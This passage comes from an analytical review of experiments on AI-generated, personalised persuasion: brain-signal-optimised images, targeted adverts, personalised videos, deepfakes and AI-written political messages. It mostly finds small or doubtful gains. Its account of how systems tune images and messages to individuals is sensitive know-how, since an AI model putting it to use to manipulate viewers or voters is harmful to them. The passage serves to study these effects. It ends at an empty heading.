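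The search succeeded partly because the researchers made it much easier by narrowing it. When they searched over all 768 numbers that their generator used to represent an image, the search did not settle on any type of picture. So they limited it to 80 dimensions that captured the differences between animals, and it converged within about six generations, or 48 images. A persuader could narrow a search in the same way, but would need to know roughly what kind of image to look for.

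The experiment also doesn't show that the images matched fears particular to each participant. Many people dislike insects, and no condition showed participants images evolved for someone else. The search might have picked up an unusual fear, such as a fear of swans, but it could just as easily have found mostly what frightens people in general.

Images can affect feelings even when they show nothing recognisable. Marczak-Czajka, Redgrave and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of human emotional reactions to visual stimuli*, made swirling, dreamlike patterns by altering random noise to activate one layer of an image-recognition network as strongly as possible. They did this for each of the network's 144 layers and asked 150 people how pleasant and how exciting the results felt. Patterns from some layers scored reliably above or below average on these scales. Hue and visual clutter helped predict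 how exciting an image felt, but no such feature predicted how pleasant it felt. The images were made without any information about the viewer.

### Faces that one person finds attractive

Attractiveness is a better test of personal tuning, because about half of people's stable taste in faces is not shared with others. In *Brain-computer interface for generating personally attractive images* (2021), Spapé, Davis and colleagues combined EEG with a face generator. Participants looked at artificial faces while software analysed their brain signals for signs of attraction. The generator then produced new faces to suit each person.

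The work built on an earlier system, described in *Neuroadaptive modelling for generating images matching perceptual categories* (Kangassalo, Spapé and Ruotsalo, 2020), which used brain signals to generate images that matched what a participant had in mind. The researchers say in *Beauty is in the brain of the beholder*, an announcement from the Finnish research institute HIIT, that this was an easier problem because people largely agree on who is blond or smiling.

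Wells, in *We are "creating control over a very unknown, complex space"*, reports that the new system was 83 per cent accurate, which is impressive for a signal as noisy as EEG. But accuracy alone can't show how much of the faces' appeal was personal. That would require a comparison with faces made for other participants.

People can find a face attractive without trusting it or doing what they are asked to do. An advertiser could use a face tailored to one person's taste, but would then have to test whether the advert sold more than the same one with a generally attractive face.

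### More memorable videos

Dang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeing to Remembering*, extended the approach to video with a system called MemCrafter. It generates a five-second clip from a written prompt and uses an existing encoding model to predict the fMRI response that the clip would produce. It then estimates how memorable the clip is as

m(V) = w · r_V + b,

where r_V lists the predicted activity in 200 brain regions. Dang and colleagues fitted the weights w to data on how well people had remembered other videos. On videos held back from this fitting, the estimates had a correlation of 0.64 with people's actual memory.

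A language model is given the score and the regions that contributed to it, and rewrites the prompt. For example, it turned a request for a fox leaping through snow into a close-up of the fox plunging face-first into a drift. After 20 rounds, the system keeps the clip with the best combined score for memorability and faithfulness to the original request.

Thirty people then took a memory test in which they watched a stream of videos and pressed a key whenever they recognised one from earlier. They recognised 85.0 per cent of MemCrafter's clips and 77.1 per cent of those from Seedance-2.5, a leading video generator prompted to make its clips memorable. Between 45 and 97 other videos separated the two showings of each clip. If those also lasted five seconds each, the test measured memory over roughly four to eight minutes.

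This effect was measured in people, but the brain model may have contributed little to it. MemCrafter's clips came from a different video generator and had been revised repeatedly. Dang and colleagues found that removing the information about brain regions lowered the memorability score, but that score was a prediction. They did not test with viewers whether a system that predicted memorability directly, without estimating brain activity, would have done as well.

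The system wasn't personalised either, since every viewer's clips came from the same model of an average brain. People can also remember an advert without believing it, or even because it annoyed them.

### From a brain response to a belief

None of these experiments measured a belief or a decision. Using a brain response for persuasion would require knowing what the response means for the person and whether it leads to the intended action.

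Amygdala responses show why the first part is difficult. Jang and Kragel's models predicted stronger responses to very pleasant and very unpleasant pictures than to neutral ones. A search that maximised this response could therefore produce a laughing child or a snarling dog, which would rarely suit the same campaign. *MindPilot* acknowledges a similar problem with EEG, where very different images can produce much the same response.

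A person's own ratings avoid some of this ambiguity and are much easier to collect than brain signals. In the fear experiment, ratings worked but skin conductance did not. However, a rating given a few seconds after a picture describes a passing feeling. Neither the fear experiment nor the mood task tested how long the feeling lasted or whether it affected anything else the person did.

Feelings can help persuade someone when they are connected to the message. If Ana feels calmer after seeing a nervous beginner relax in shallow water, she may find it easier to book a swimming lesson. If a picture of a puppy improved her mood just as much, it might keep her watching until the advert appeared, but it would give her no reason to book a lesson. A system that optimised only her mood would rate the two pictures equally.

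Researchers could test whether brain signals are worth collecting by making one series of adverts for lessons using a person's EEG and another using the same person's ratings or clicks, then comparing how many people in each group book a lesson. If the EEG series did no better, a persuader would have no reason to collect EEG.

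## Do images and videos matched to the viewer sell or motivate better than generic ones?

Advertisers and health campaigns already collect ratings, clicks and sales, which measure persuasion more directly than brain signals do. Several studies have used such measures to compare matched adverts and images with generic ones, though the two versions often differed in ways besides the matching.

### Do a person's values predict which images will motivate them?

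Kim and colleagues built PVP, a collection of 28,454 persuasive images, and gathered information about the people who rated them. Its 596 messages ask for everyday behaviour, such as fastening a seatbelt or doing yoga every morning. For each message, a language model wrote reasons to comply using nine strategies. Eight were the positive and negative forms of four themes: how other people would see the viewer, how the viewer would feel, how other people would feel, and other consequences, such as harm or wealth. The ninth was to show that many people already do it.

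Each strategy had three reasons, and the researchers illustrated each reason with one picture from the image generator DALL-E and one from Google's image search. That made 54 pictures per message, about six of which they later discarded. Suitable pictures were much easier to get from DALL-E. An automatic check rejected 1,931 of its pictures for not conveying the intended reason, compared with 133,556 from Google. Raters also found the DALL-E pictures slightly more persuasive.

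A Korean survey company recruited 2,521 raters, split evenly by sex and by age group, from the twenties to the fifties. Each person rated the pictures for one message, imagining that they did not already follow it, and four people rated each picture. The raters then filled in questionnaires about their personality, basic values (such as security and achievement) and moral concerns (such as fairness and loyalty).

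Across the whole group, pictures of bad feelings the viewer might experience averaged 5.83 out of 10, while pictures of the viewer making a bad impression averaged 3.73. A campaign could choose the higher-scoring strategy without knowing anything about the individual.

To find out what personal information adds, Kim and colleagues trained versions of a small language model to predict each rating. Every version received the message and a description of the picture, and all but one also received the rater's answers to one questionnaire.

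| Information about the rater | Correlation with real ratings | Ranking score | Typical error (points out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 0.25 | 0.42 | 3.40 |
| Moral concerns | 0.25 | 0.42 | 3.48 |
| Personality | 0.23 | 0.43 | 3.66 |
| None | 0.23 | 0.43 | 3.78 |

Personalisation accounts for the rise in the correlation from 0.23 without the rater's values to 0.25 with them. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in ratings that each explains, which rose by about one percentage point, from 5.3 to 6.3 per cent. If a system used these models to pick the best of 100 pictures, the expected gain would rise from 0.58 to 0.63 standard deviations.

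Even this small improvement may not help a system choose a picture. The model may only have learned which people rate everything higher, as the older raters in this study tended to do. The ranking scores, which give the most weight to putting the best pictures first, were no higher with personal information than without it, which is consistent with this explanation.

The typical error fell from 3.78 to 3.40 points, but both figures are large. If ratings had been spread evenly from 0 to 10, always guessing 5 would have given a typical error of about 3.2. This comparison is only rough because the real ratings clustered around the middle, with extra peaks at 0 and 10.

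Personal information improved predictions more for messages about managing money, where people's priorities differ, than for safety messages that nearly everyone considers important.

The four people who rated each picture hardly agreed, averaging −0.03 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the raters' different values, but careless or inconsistent ratings would produce the same result. The PVP raters saw only three pictures twice, too few to separate private taste from error as Hönekopp did. If most of the disagreement is private taste, these questionnaires captured very little of it, but if most is error, no questionnaire could predict it.

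### How a trait can correlate at 0.95

Kim and colleagues also report much larger correlations between personality and particular strategies. Agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood) each had a correlation of 0.95 with ratings of pictures that showed bad consequences. Taken at face value, these correlations mean that either score alone would predict the ratings almost perfectly, even though a model with all five personality scores reached only 0.23 overall.

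The correlation of 0.95 is probably a result of how it was calculated. The researchers sorted people's scores on each trait into four bins, from low to high, and then calculated a Spearman correlation, which compares the order of two sets of numbers and ignores the size of the gaps between them. They don't explain how they combined the ratings beforehand, but a correlation this high would be quite ordinary for averages and very surprising for individual ratings.

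For example, suppose the average ratings in the four bins, from least to most agreeable, were 4.60, 4.64, 4.67 and 4.71. The averages rise with every bin, so their Spearman correlation with the bins is 1. But the averages for the most and least agreeable bins differ by only about a tenth of a point, which would hardly help predict one person's rating.

Nine strategies and 20 traits and values also make 180 pairs in which a high correlation could appear by chance. Four averages in random order will rise from first to last one time in 24, so if the researchers compared averages for the four bins, they could expect seven or eight perfect correlations by luck. A better test would find the strongest pairs using half of the raters and check whether they held up in the other half.

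### Scoring a generator with a model

Kim and colleagues then had three language models write descriptions of pictures to suit a particular person's values, and scored the results with their best predictor, the one with a correlation of 0.25. A small model they trained on highly rated PVP pictures averaged 4.77 out of 10, compared with 4.59 for GPT-4o-mini and 4.45 for GPT-4o.

This is weak evidence that the trained model would persuade people better. The models produced only descriptions of pictures, which the predictor scored, so nobody saw any actual pictures. The winning generator and the predictor also started from the same language model and learned from overlapping data, so the generator may have learned to produce whatever the predictor happens to score highly. In Maerten and colleagues' tests, viewers disliked pictures that preference models scored highly, even though those models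 had no such connection to the generator.

The scores also don't show whether personalisation helped. All three generators received the viewer's values, and there was no version without them.

### Matching adverts to personality

Matz, Segalin and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Personal Appeal of Marketing Images Using Computational Methods*, came closer to isolating the effect of a match. Their software measured 89 features of each image, and a model used these to predict what kind of personality the image would appeal to most. They then showed new images to people and compared each person's personality with the predicted one. In simplified form, the question was whether c is above zero in

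liking = a + b × (the image's general appeal) + c × (the fit between image and person).

Matz and colleagues could better predict how much people liked an image when they considered how well it matched the viewer, even after allowing for the image's general appeal. The match also improved predictions of people's attitudes and intentions to buy. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, where one of the researchers works, people felt more favourable towards both the matching images and the brands that used them.

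The PVP results show predictions that were better, but only slightly. The outcomes measured were also attitudes and intentions, not sales, and matching by personality is targeting rather than tailoring to the individual.

For *Self-relevance predicts the aesthetic appeal of real and synthetic artworks*, researchers chose photographs that reflected details of each participant's life, such as their memories, and used neural networks to repaint them in the style of existing artworks. The 45 participants found these pictures more appealing than matched control images. The researchers could personalise the pictures without a long search because they already knew something important about each person. But participants only rated how attractive the pictures were, so the study did not test whether personalised images sell products.

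AI-written adverts can match personality about as well as human-written ones. The first of two studies in *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested adverts written for people high in openness or neuroticism. The 400 participants preferred the AI version 51.1 per cent of the time and the human version 48.9 per cent. With 400 independent choices, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, so either version could still have a small advantage.

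Both sets of adverts in the first study were personalised, so it compared the writers rather than matched and generic messages. It also used only text. The second study added images and asked 800 people to compare AI and human adverts based on general principles such as authority and scarcity. The AI adverts won 59.1 per cent of the time without any personalisation. The two studies differed in too many ways to show that general appeals work better than personal ones, but the second shows that AI can improve an advert without information about who will see it.

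The broadest evidence on matching is *How persuasive is personalized advertising?* (Yeo, Chu and Li, 2025), which combined 53 experiments. Personalised adverts generally produced better attitudes and stronger intentions than generic ones. MediaCat's *Personalised ads slightly more effective, says study* reports that the overall effect was modest, based on 114 estimates from more than 11,000 people.

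Adverts based on people's real browsing or searches had significantly stronger effects than personalised adverts that people were only asked to imagine, which had no significant effect. Adverts that used personal data subtly also did better than those that mentioned the person's name or location. Personalisation gave no advantage in political or charity adverts.

Yeo and colleagues also tested why personalised adverts work. Their analysis suggested that people responded better because the adverts seemed more relevant to them. A feeling of intrusion did not explain the results. This evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison, because liking an advert may lead people to rate it as more relevant.

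These experiments measured what people thought and what they intended to do. Webb and Sheeran found that a change in intentions tends to produce a smaller change in behaviour, so a modest effect on intentions could mean a very small one on sales.

### A personalised video on WhatsApp

Clicks are at least a measure of behaviour. Kapoor and Kumar (2025), in *Frontiers*, ran a WhatsApp experiment with an Indian retailer of eco-friendly products, randomly assigning customers to receive a personalised video made with AI, a personalised image or a generic video.

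The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?* describes how software turned 10 to 15 minutes of footage of the brand's ambassador into a digital double whose voice and face could follow any script. In one example, the double greeted a customer called Esha by name and mentioned a new range of cleaning sheets, because she had bought eco-friendly washing-up liquid before. It invited customers who had stopped buying to revisit the website, and encouraged registered users who had never bought anything to switch to the brand. The retailer's marketing staff controlled what the messages said, so the AI produced the videos but did not work out what would persuade each person.

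In Kapoor and Kumar's experiment with 21,328 people, the personalised videos raised the click rate by 9.4 percentage points over the personalised images and by 6.5 points over the generic video. Zaino, in *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?*, describes the click rates as 9.4 and 6.5 per cent higher, but Kapoor and Kumar's abstract reports gains of six to nine percentage points.

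A relative gain of 6.5 per cent is much smaller than a gain of 6.5 percentage points. On a click rate of 10 per cent, for example, it would add 0.65 percentage points.

The two gains also answer different questions.

| Comparison | Difference in click rate | What differed between the adverts |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised video and personalised image | 9.4 points | Video or still image, and how it was made |
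| Personalised video and generic video | 6.5 points | Personal or generic message, and probably how it was made |
| Generic video and personalised image | 2.9 points, by subtraction | Video or still image, and generic or personal message |

The larger gain is weak evidence about personalisation, because both groups received personalised adverts. It mainly reflects the advantage of a talking video over a picture with text. The comparison between the two videos is more useful, but it still doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy says the AI adverts competed with adverts made using more traditional technologies, so the digital double itself may have attracted some of the clicks.

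The way an advert is made can affect clicks. New York University's Stern School of Business reports on experiments in which visual adverts made entirely by AI got click rates up to 19 per cent higher than those made by human experts. Kapoor and Kumar could have separated this effect from that of personalisation by having the same digital double deliver a generic message to one group.

Another group could have received a greeting by name followed by a message written for a different customer. This would show whether customers clicked because of the recommendation or because they heard "Hi, Esha". Yeo and colleagues' finding about quiet personalisation suggests that a name might put people off, yet these videos used names and did well. Customers may not mind when a shop they already know greets them by name.

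Surprisingly, the generic video got about 2.9 percentage points more clicks than the personalised image (calculated by subtraction). A retailer choosing between only those two would have got more clicks by showing everyone the same video.

Each customer received only one advert, so novelty may explain part of the gain. A video that says a customer's name is striking the first time but may be annoying by the twentieth. Customers are more likely to receive that many because the videos are cheap to make. The researchers estimate that 10,000 would cost about $13 each, including the original filming and the digital double, compared with about $120 each if a celebrity recorded them all.

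### Different pictures for different shoppers

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One Size, Many Fits*, tested advert images tailored to different groups at the Chinese online retailer JD.com. Their system keeps the product the same and changes the background. For example, one group might see running shoes in a natural landscape while another sees them on a sports field.

The developers did not fix the groups in advance, because the traits that matter depend on the product. In their examples, men and women preferred different pictures of smartphones, while for shoes the difference was between younger and older people. The system works as follows:

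1. A model learns to predict clicks from the image, the product's title and the user's characteristics, such as age, gender, location and purchasing power.
2. For each product, the system sorts users with similar predicted preferences into at most five groups.
3. A language model receives a summary of one group and writes a prompt for that group's picture, which an image generator then draws.
4. A reward model predicts which of two pictures the group would click more often, and the developers use its choices to train the language model.

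The training data covered about 40 million users, 2.1 million products and 9.6 million advert images over three weeks. The results give some idea of how much knowing the user helps to predict clicks. Given one advert that somebody clicked and one that somebody did not, a model using only the image scored the clicked one higher about 60 per cent of the time. Adding the user's characteristics and the product's title as separate inputs raised this to 61 per cent. Letting the model also learn how the inputs combine, so that age might matter for shoes but not for phones, raised it to 64 per cent.

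Lu and colleagues then ran a live test for a week with 10,000 popular products.

| Method | Clicks per 10,000 showings |
|---|---|
| Language model before training on preferences | 146 |
| Best competing method, with no groups | 151 |
| The new method without group information | 148 |
| The new method with group information | 154 |

The best estimate, from the last two rows, is that grouping adds 6 clicks per 10,000 showings, a relative increase of about 4 per cent. Compared with the best competing method, the increase is only 2 per cent. These are small gains, though 2 per cent more clicks could be worth a lot to a very large shop.

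The researchers do not report how many times each advert appeared, so we cannot confirm that the test was large enough to detect the difference reliably, but it probably was. By the same calculation as for click rates earlier, detecting a difference between 148 and 154 clicks per 10,000 reliably takes about 650,000 showings for each method, which is only 65 per product across 10,000 products.

When the developers removed the group information, they left out the exercises in which the language model learned about groups, so some of the 4 per cent gain could come from that extra training. They also never showed one group the pictures made for another, so some of the gain may not come from matching the pictures to the group.

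This is targeting by group, with at most five versions of each product's picture. It shows that grouping people by what they are likely to click can help a little, but it doesn't show how much more a system would gain by tailoring pictures to each shopper.

### Choosing the viewer as well as the advert

Another test found no gain from tailoring adverts to demographic groups. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues ran adverts on Meta's platforms in the UK for a newspaper article. They tailored only the text, with versions for women, men, people aged 18 to 24 and people aged 55 and over. Language models adapted the text by changing the tone, adding themes that might interest the group, or emphasising the parts of the article most likely to appeal to it.

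None of the three approaches significantly increased the overall share of people who reacted to the advert, for example by liking or sharing it. Changing the tone seemed to backfire with older people. 14 per cent of them reacted to that version, compared with 19 per cent for the generic text and 13 per cent for the picture with no text.

These results do not contradict the ones from JD.com, because the test was too small to detect an effect that small. Between about 480 and 820 people in each group saw each version, and usually around 20 per cent of them reacted. With 600 people per version, the test could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 percentage points. A relative gain of 4 per cent, like the one at JD.com, would raise a 20 per cent reaction rate by less than 1 point.

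As in many experiments on advertising platforms, the test may also have shown each advert to different kinds of people. Meta's software splits the audience among the adverts, then selects who in each part sees them, favouring people it predicts will react. An advert can therefore do well because it was shown to a more receptive audience.

El Fraihi and colleagues measured this effect by running adverts without telling Meta whom to reach. Men made up 62.7 per cent of the audience for a picture with no text. When the text had a tone intended for women, the share of men fell to 54.4 per cent. Two of the three versions of text intended for older people reduced their share of the audience from 14 per cent to about 8 per cent. Tailoring a message may therefore change who sees it, even if it doesn't change how anyone responds.

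The researchers also surveyed 800 people about which versions they preferred. Men, women and young people most often chose the generic text, although it had done no better on the platform. Older people thought that others their age would like the version with the adapted tone, which had apparently put older viewers off. Asking people what would persuade them, or people like them, is therefore an unreliable substitute for testing it.

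### A personal letter that did not raise donations

Selling a product is often easier than getting people to give something up. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) tried to increase support for climate action among American parents. The experiment used text, but it is a useful comparison because the messages were strongly personalised and the researchers measured real donations.

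Parents read about two possible versions of 2050, one with limited climate action and one with much more. One group read a factual report, another read AI-written letters from an unnamed person living in that year, and the third read letters that seemed to come from their own child. Parents in the third group supplied their child's name, age, gender and location, and chose an avatar that matched how they imagined the child. At the end, parents could keep a 50-cent bonus or donate it to a tree-planting charity.

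Both kinds of letter made parents more concerned about future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policies or on donations. The estimated increase in the donation rate, compared with the report, was 4 percentage points for the letter from the parent's own child and 3 for the letter from a stranger. The difference between the two letters, which is the effect of personalisation, was far too small to distinguish from chance.

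A small benefit is still possible, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the child's letter ran from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 10. The researchers had planned from the start to analyse only parents who opened both versions of the future, which left 1,654 of the 2,422 who had passed the quality checks. The report group had 659 people and the letters group had 480, so parents may have been more likely to abandon the letters. If so, those who remained in each group may have differed in ways that random assignment was meant to prevent.

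Still, the letters also made the better future seem less likely, which may have cancelled out some of the benefit of greater concern. This is a reason not to judge a message by the feelings it produces. A picture of the child in a flooded street might move parents more, but it could discourage them in the same way. Yeo and colleagues' finding that personalisation gave charity adverts no advantage fits this result. Political messages may work differently, because voters often start with firm loyalties.

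### What ratings, clicks and purchases show

A rating records how someone responds to a picture when a researcher asks them to consider it. Ratings are useful for testing whether matching matters at all, because the researcher can directly compare one person's ratings of many pictures. But the PVP raters had to estimate how much a picture would motivate them in an imagined situation, and people have little practice at this.

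Clicks record how people respond to an advert in ordinary life rather than in an imagined situation. They are good evidence that people noticed the advert and wanted to see more. But a personalised advert can attract clicks from people who are only curious about how the advertiser knew their name. They may be less likely to buy than people who click on a plain advert, and a system that counts only clicks would treat both groups the same.

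Purchases are the right measure for a shop, but they are much harder to use because they are rare. If 3 per cent of the people who clicked on the JD.com adverts bought something, and the extra clickers were just as likely to buy, detecting the effect of grouping on sales would take about 22 million showings of each version, compared with 650,000 for clicks. AgenticGen raised the share of clicks that led to a purchase or other desired action, but its videos were not personalised.

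Some of the purchase evidence may also be weaker than it looks. Meguellati and colleagues cite earlier work by Matz and others in which fitting adverts to people's psychological traits substantially changed their behaviour. Those adverts ran on Facebook, which chooses who sees each advert, and that can make one advert look more effective than another.

Even a reliable increase in sales may only mean that people bought sooner. Someone who buys cleaning sheets after seeing a personalised video might have bought them the following week anyway, so the seller should compare total spending over several months, not just on the day of the advert. People can also buy without changing their beliefs. Esha already bought eco-friendly products, so the video only had to remind her that the shop sold another one.

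## Do video and personalisation change political beliefs and votes more?

Because votes are secret, experiments on political persuasion mostly measure survey answers, such as how strongly people support a policy or whether they would vote for a candidate who supports it. Most also test either the format of a message or how well it fits the person, not both.

### Video against text

*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) tested how much a message gains from being shown as video instead of text. One of its two experiments used 48 political adverts, and the other used 24 popular YouTube clips about Covid-19. For each message, participants watched the video, read a transcript or received no information. They then said whether they found the message believable and whether they agreed with it.

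In a study of 7,609 people, participants were more likely to believe that something had happened if they saw it on video. Video also did more to change their attitudes, but MIT News' *Is watching believing?* reports that this advantage was only a third as large as the one for belief. David Rand, one of the researchers, compares this to an advert for stain remover, where believing that the stain really disappeared is separate from wanting to buy the product.

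Video's advantage is small in absolute terms, but it may not be small compared with the effect of the text. MIT News reports that the gap between video and transcript was as large as the gap between transcript and no information, which would mean that video had twice the effect of the transcript. For example, if the transcript raised agreement by 2 points, the video would have raised it by 4. MIT News treats the equal gaps as a sign of how little video adds, but a campaign that reaches millions of people might care a lot about the difference.

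The transcripts also described what viewers could see, as Hendrix (2021) explains in *Researchers: Video may be more believable than text, but not necessarily more persuasive*. Both groups therefore received nearly the same information, which makes the study a good test of format. A newspaper article about the same advert would leave out much of what the camera showed, so the difference between watching and reading could be larger in ordinary life.

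Participants also had to look at whatever the researchers gave them, whereas people scrolling through a feed might stop for a video and skip an article. The evidence that they do is mixed. Wittenberg's *Is the Medium Still the Message?* found that political videos on Facebook attracted more interest than news articles. But people in a controlled experiment showed no consistent preference for video when they chose what to view and share. Another of the experiments found that both video and text still had an effect several days later.

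Later work sometimes makes the evidence seem more extensive than it is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites two large studies as reasons not to expect much from video. One is the 2021 paper. The other tested listening rather than video, and found that video conversations were no more persuasive when the persuader also listened attentively and without judgement.

A newer experiment, *Let's Get Reel* (2026), compared AI-generated video with a long text, the same kind of text with AI-generated images, and a short written scenario, all about international relations. The video did not produce the strongest feelings, although the researchers had expected it to.

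Text can even persuade more people than video when it is longer and interactive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested arguments for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states offer their residents. Some participants watched a human advocate argue for this in a video of 30 to 60 seconds, and others discussed it in a text chat with an AI model. Compared with an unrelated video, the advocate raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points and the AI models raised it by 20.3.

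This comparison also tested more than format. The AI typically wrote 614 words, about four times as many as most people could speak in a minute, and it could respond to each person's objections. The researchers also planned to test a video arguing against raising the minimum wage, but a technical fault showed viewers a blank page, so they took an estimate from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the participants. The video's estimated effect was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the AI chats.

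### False images and videos

*Beyond textual disinformation* (Hameleers and van der Meer, 2026) tested the common worry that fake videos will deceive voters because they look like proof. The study showed 982 American adults made-up news articles on two subjects. One made a false claim about a missile strike on flight MH370, the Malaysian airliner that disappeared in 2014. The other reported a peace deal between the Russian and Ukrainian presidents that never happened. Participants saw each false story as text alone, with an AI-generated still image, or with a real video taken out of context.

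The format made no difference to how credible people found the story about the missing airliner. The real video made the story about the war in Ukraine more credible than text alone did, and made people more willing to engage with it. AI-generated images rarely did better than text. The format did not affect people's emotions in either case. Hameleers and van der Meer suggest that visual disinformation works better when plausible real footage exists. There is plenty of footage of the two presidents but none of the airliner's disappearance.

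The experiment took place in December 2023, so its results for AI images may not apply to today's generators. But the out-of-context video shows that people may not need a generator to deceive others. Fact-checks reduced the credibility of all three formats by similar amounts.

Other experiments have also found that video does not automatically make a lie more convincing. In *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation*, Hameleers (2024) found false political videos no more credible than the same disinformation in text. Deepfakes, which use AI to make people appear to say or do things they never did, were less credible than crudely edited videos.

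Video can help people detect a fake. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, 2,215 participants tried to tell real political speeches from fabricated ones. They identified both kinds more accurately when they had sound and pictures. The improvement in spotting fabricated speeches probably depends on flaws in the fakes, so it may shrink as generators improve.

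A fake video can do harm even when viewers doubt it. *Beyond Credibility* describes an experiment that showed 802 people a deepfake, a crudely edited video or a real video out of context, each with the same false message about a politician. People found the deepfake and the crude edit unconvincing, yet both left viewers with a false belief, and the deepfake also lowered their opinion of the politician. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports similar results from a study that followed voters over time. The videos hurt the politician's image but didn't change viewers' wider political beliefs, and in the United States a second viewing increased the damage.

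These results make credibility ratings hard to use as a measure of persuasion. The 2021 experiments found a large gain in believability but a much smaller one in persuasion, and the deepfake studies found persuasion despite very little believability. Hameleers and van der Meer measured credibility, emotion and willingness to engage, so their experiment does not show how much any of the three formats changed people's views.

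### Political messages matched to personality and values

The ChatGPT experiments described earlier found that personalised messages had more influence, and some of them were about politics. ChatGPT wrote five speeches in favour of climate action, each appealing to one moral value: care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity. In one experiment, 192 people divided 100 points between the speeches according to how persuasive they found them. People who cared more about fairness, loyalty or authority gave more points to the speech that appealed to that value. There was no such pattern for care or purity.

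In a stricter test, 320 people each read only one speech, based on either fairness or loyalty. As the researchers expected, liberals rated the fairness speech relatively highly, and conservatives did the same for the loyalty speech. But matching the speech to people's politics had no detectable effect on how much money they said they would give to the politician.

The participants' ratings show which speech they thought made the better case, but these results don't show that anybody changed their mind about the climate. Someone who already supports climate action can find a speech very persuasive without changing their opinion.

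Comparing a matched speech with a mismatched one can also make personalisation look more useful than it is. Suppose people rate a speech that suits them at 5.2 out of 7, a generic speech at 5.0 and a speech that suits somebody else at 4.8. The matched speech beats the mismatched one by 0.4 points, but a campaign that switched from generic to matched speeches would gain only 0.2. The ChatGPT researchers compared personalised messages with generic ones only for adverts. Personalisation clearly helped to sell a weekend in Rome, but its effect on an advert for trainers could have been due to chance.

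Tech Policy Press' *Study suggests we should worry about political microtargeting powered by generative AI* describes another positive result with similar limits. People rated how persuasive they found political adverts and took a test of the personality trait openness to experience. Their ratings suggested that AI models could identify which adverts would appeal to more or less open people. The researchers then had a model write versions of existing adverts for each group, but used a language model to check how well the versions fitted their audiences. The study again measured perceived persuasiveness, not changes in political opinion.

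### Customised messages against one good argument

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, measured people's opinions before and after each message and used a strong generic argument as the comparison. One experiment concerned immigration and had 1,862 participants. The other, with 1,819, concerned teachers' social and political views in the classroom. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's own position, in one of four ways:

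- a single generic message with strong arguments
- a single message customised to the participant's personal traits and political views
- a conversation of six turns in which it argued its case directly
- a conversation of six turns in which it asked questions to help participants find their own reasons to change their minds

Most of these approaches moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with the control groups. The customised message and the direct conversation each did about as well as the generic message. The questioning approach tended to do worst, although the researchers had expected it to do best. Participants' willingness to vote for a hypothetical candidate who shared the message's position rose by a similar amount, and customisation again made no clear difference.

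Customisation could still have a small benefit. Argyle and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 points between treatments, so they could easily have missed a gain of 1 point. Since the message moves opinions by only 2.5 to 4 points, a further point would make it 25 to 40 per cent more effective.

The customised messages may also have differed little from the generic ones. The researchers had another AI model summarise each message's core argument in one sentence, and the summaries overlapped heavily across treatments. They intended this overlap, because they wanted to test customisation without changing the quality of the argument. But it means GPT-4 mostly presented similar arguments in different ways. A persuader who found a completely different argument for each person might do better.

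The results fit with other research that measured opinions. In an earlier experiment that Argyle and colleagues cite, messages a language model tailored to the reader moved opinions by 4.83 points, while untailored messages moved them by 6.20. The difference could have been due to chance, but there was no sign that tailoring helped. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) tested AI conversations about national elections in three countries and found that facts and evidence were central to persuasion and personalisation was largely unnecessary.

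Argyle and colleagues also describe a more promising method, developed by Tappin and others. Researchers test many messages on people, then use machine learning to find which work best on which groups, rather than asking a model to guess what will suit someone. On single issues, this targeting has made messages about 70 per cent more persuasive, but only when it divided people by one trait. This suggests that knowing which messages worked on similar people helps more than having a detailed personal profile.

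The most effective trait to target may also vary by country. *AI meets politics* (2026) compares AI-generated messages targeted by political orientation, age and personality across 15 countries. Political orientation seems the most promising of the three, because it is closest to the opinions a campaign wants to change.

The positive and negative findings on personalisation conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different comparisons and measures. People tend to prefer messages that suit them, especially over messages that suit somebody else. Most of this advantage disappears when researchers use a good generic message as the comparison and measure what people believe afterwards. Field tests with adverts give another reason for caution. El Fraihi and colleagues found that survey preferences did not predict how people reacted on Meta's platforms.

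### A candidate with the voter's own face

All these personalised messages were text. In *Facial Similarity between Voters and Candidates Causes Influence*, Bailenson and colleagues (2008) blended photographs of candidates with each participant's own face. People tend to like others who resemble them, and the researchers tested whether this would affect which candidate participants chose.

One experiment took place in the week of Florida's 2006 election for governor, with a national sample of voters who mostly did not know the candidates. Each participant saw candidates' faces blended with either the participant's own face or another voter's. Participants preferred the candidates blended with their own face, and they did not notice the blending. The comparison faces were blends too, so the preference cannot be due to blending making faces look smoother and more attractive.

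The effect was weaker when people knew more about the candidates. A week before the 2004 presidential election, the researchers did the same with George W. Bush and John Kerry. Strong supporters of either party were unmoved, but independents and people with weak party loyalties preferred the candidate whose image included some of their own face. In a third experiment, with possible candidates for 2008, party and policy mattered much more than appearance, though facial similarity still helped candidates people did not know well.

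This is good evidence that tuning an image to an individual can affect political preferences. The tuning needed only one photograph of each person and, as with the artworks based on people's memories, no long search.

But the participants stated their preference in a survey, soon after seeing a picture. In a real campaign, they would also see the candidate's real face on television and posters, which might weaken the effect, or make voters suspicious if they noticed the difference. Researchers could now repeat the experiment cheaply with video, let participants see normal news coverage for a few weeks, and then ask again.

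### AI against expert persuaders

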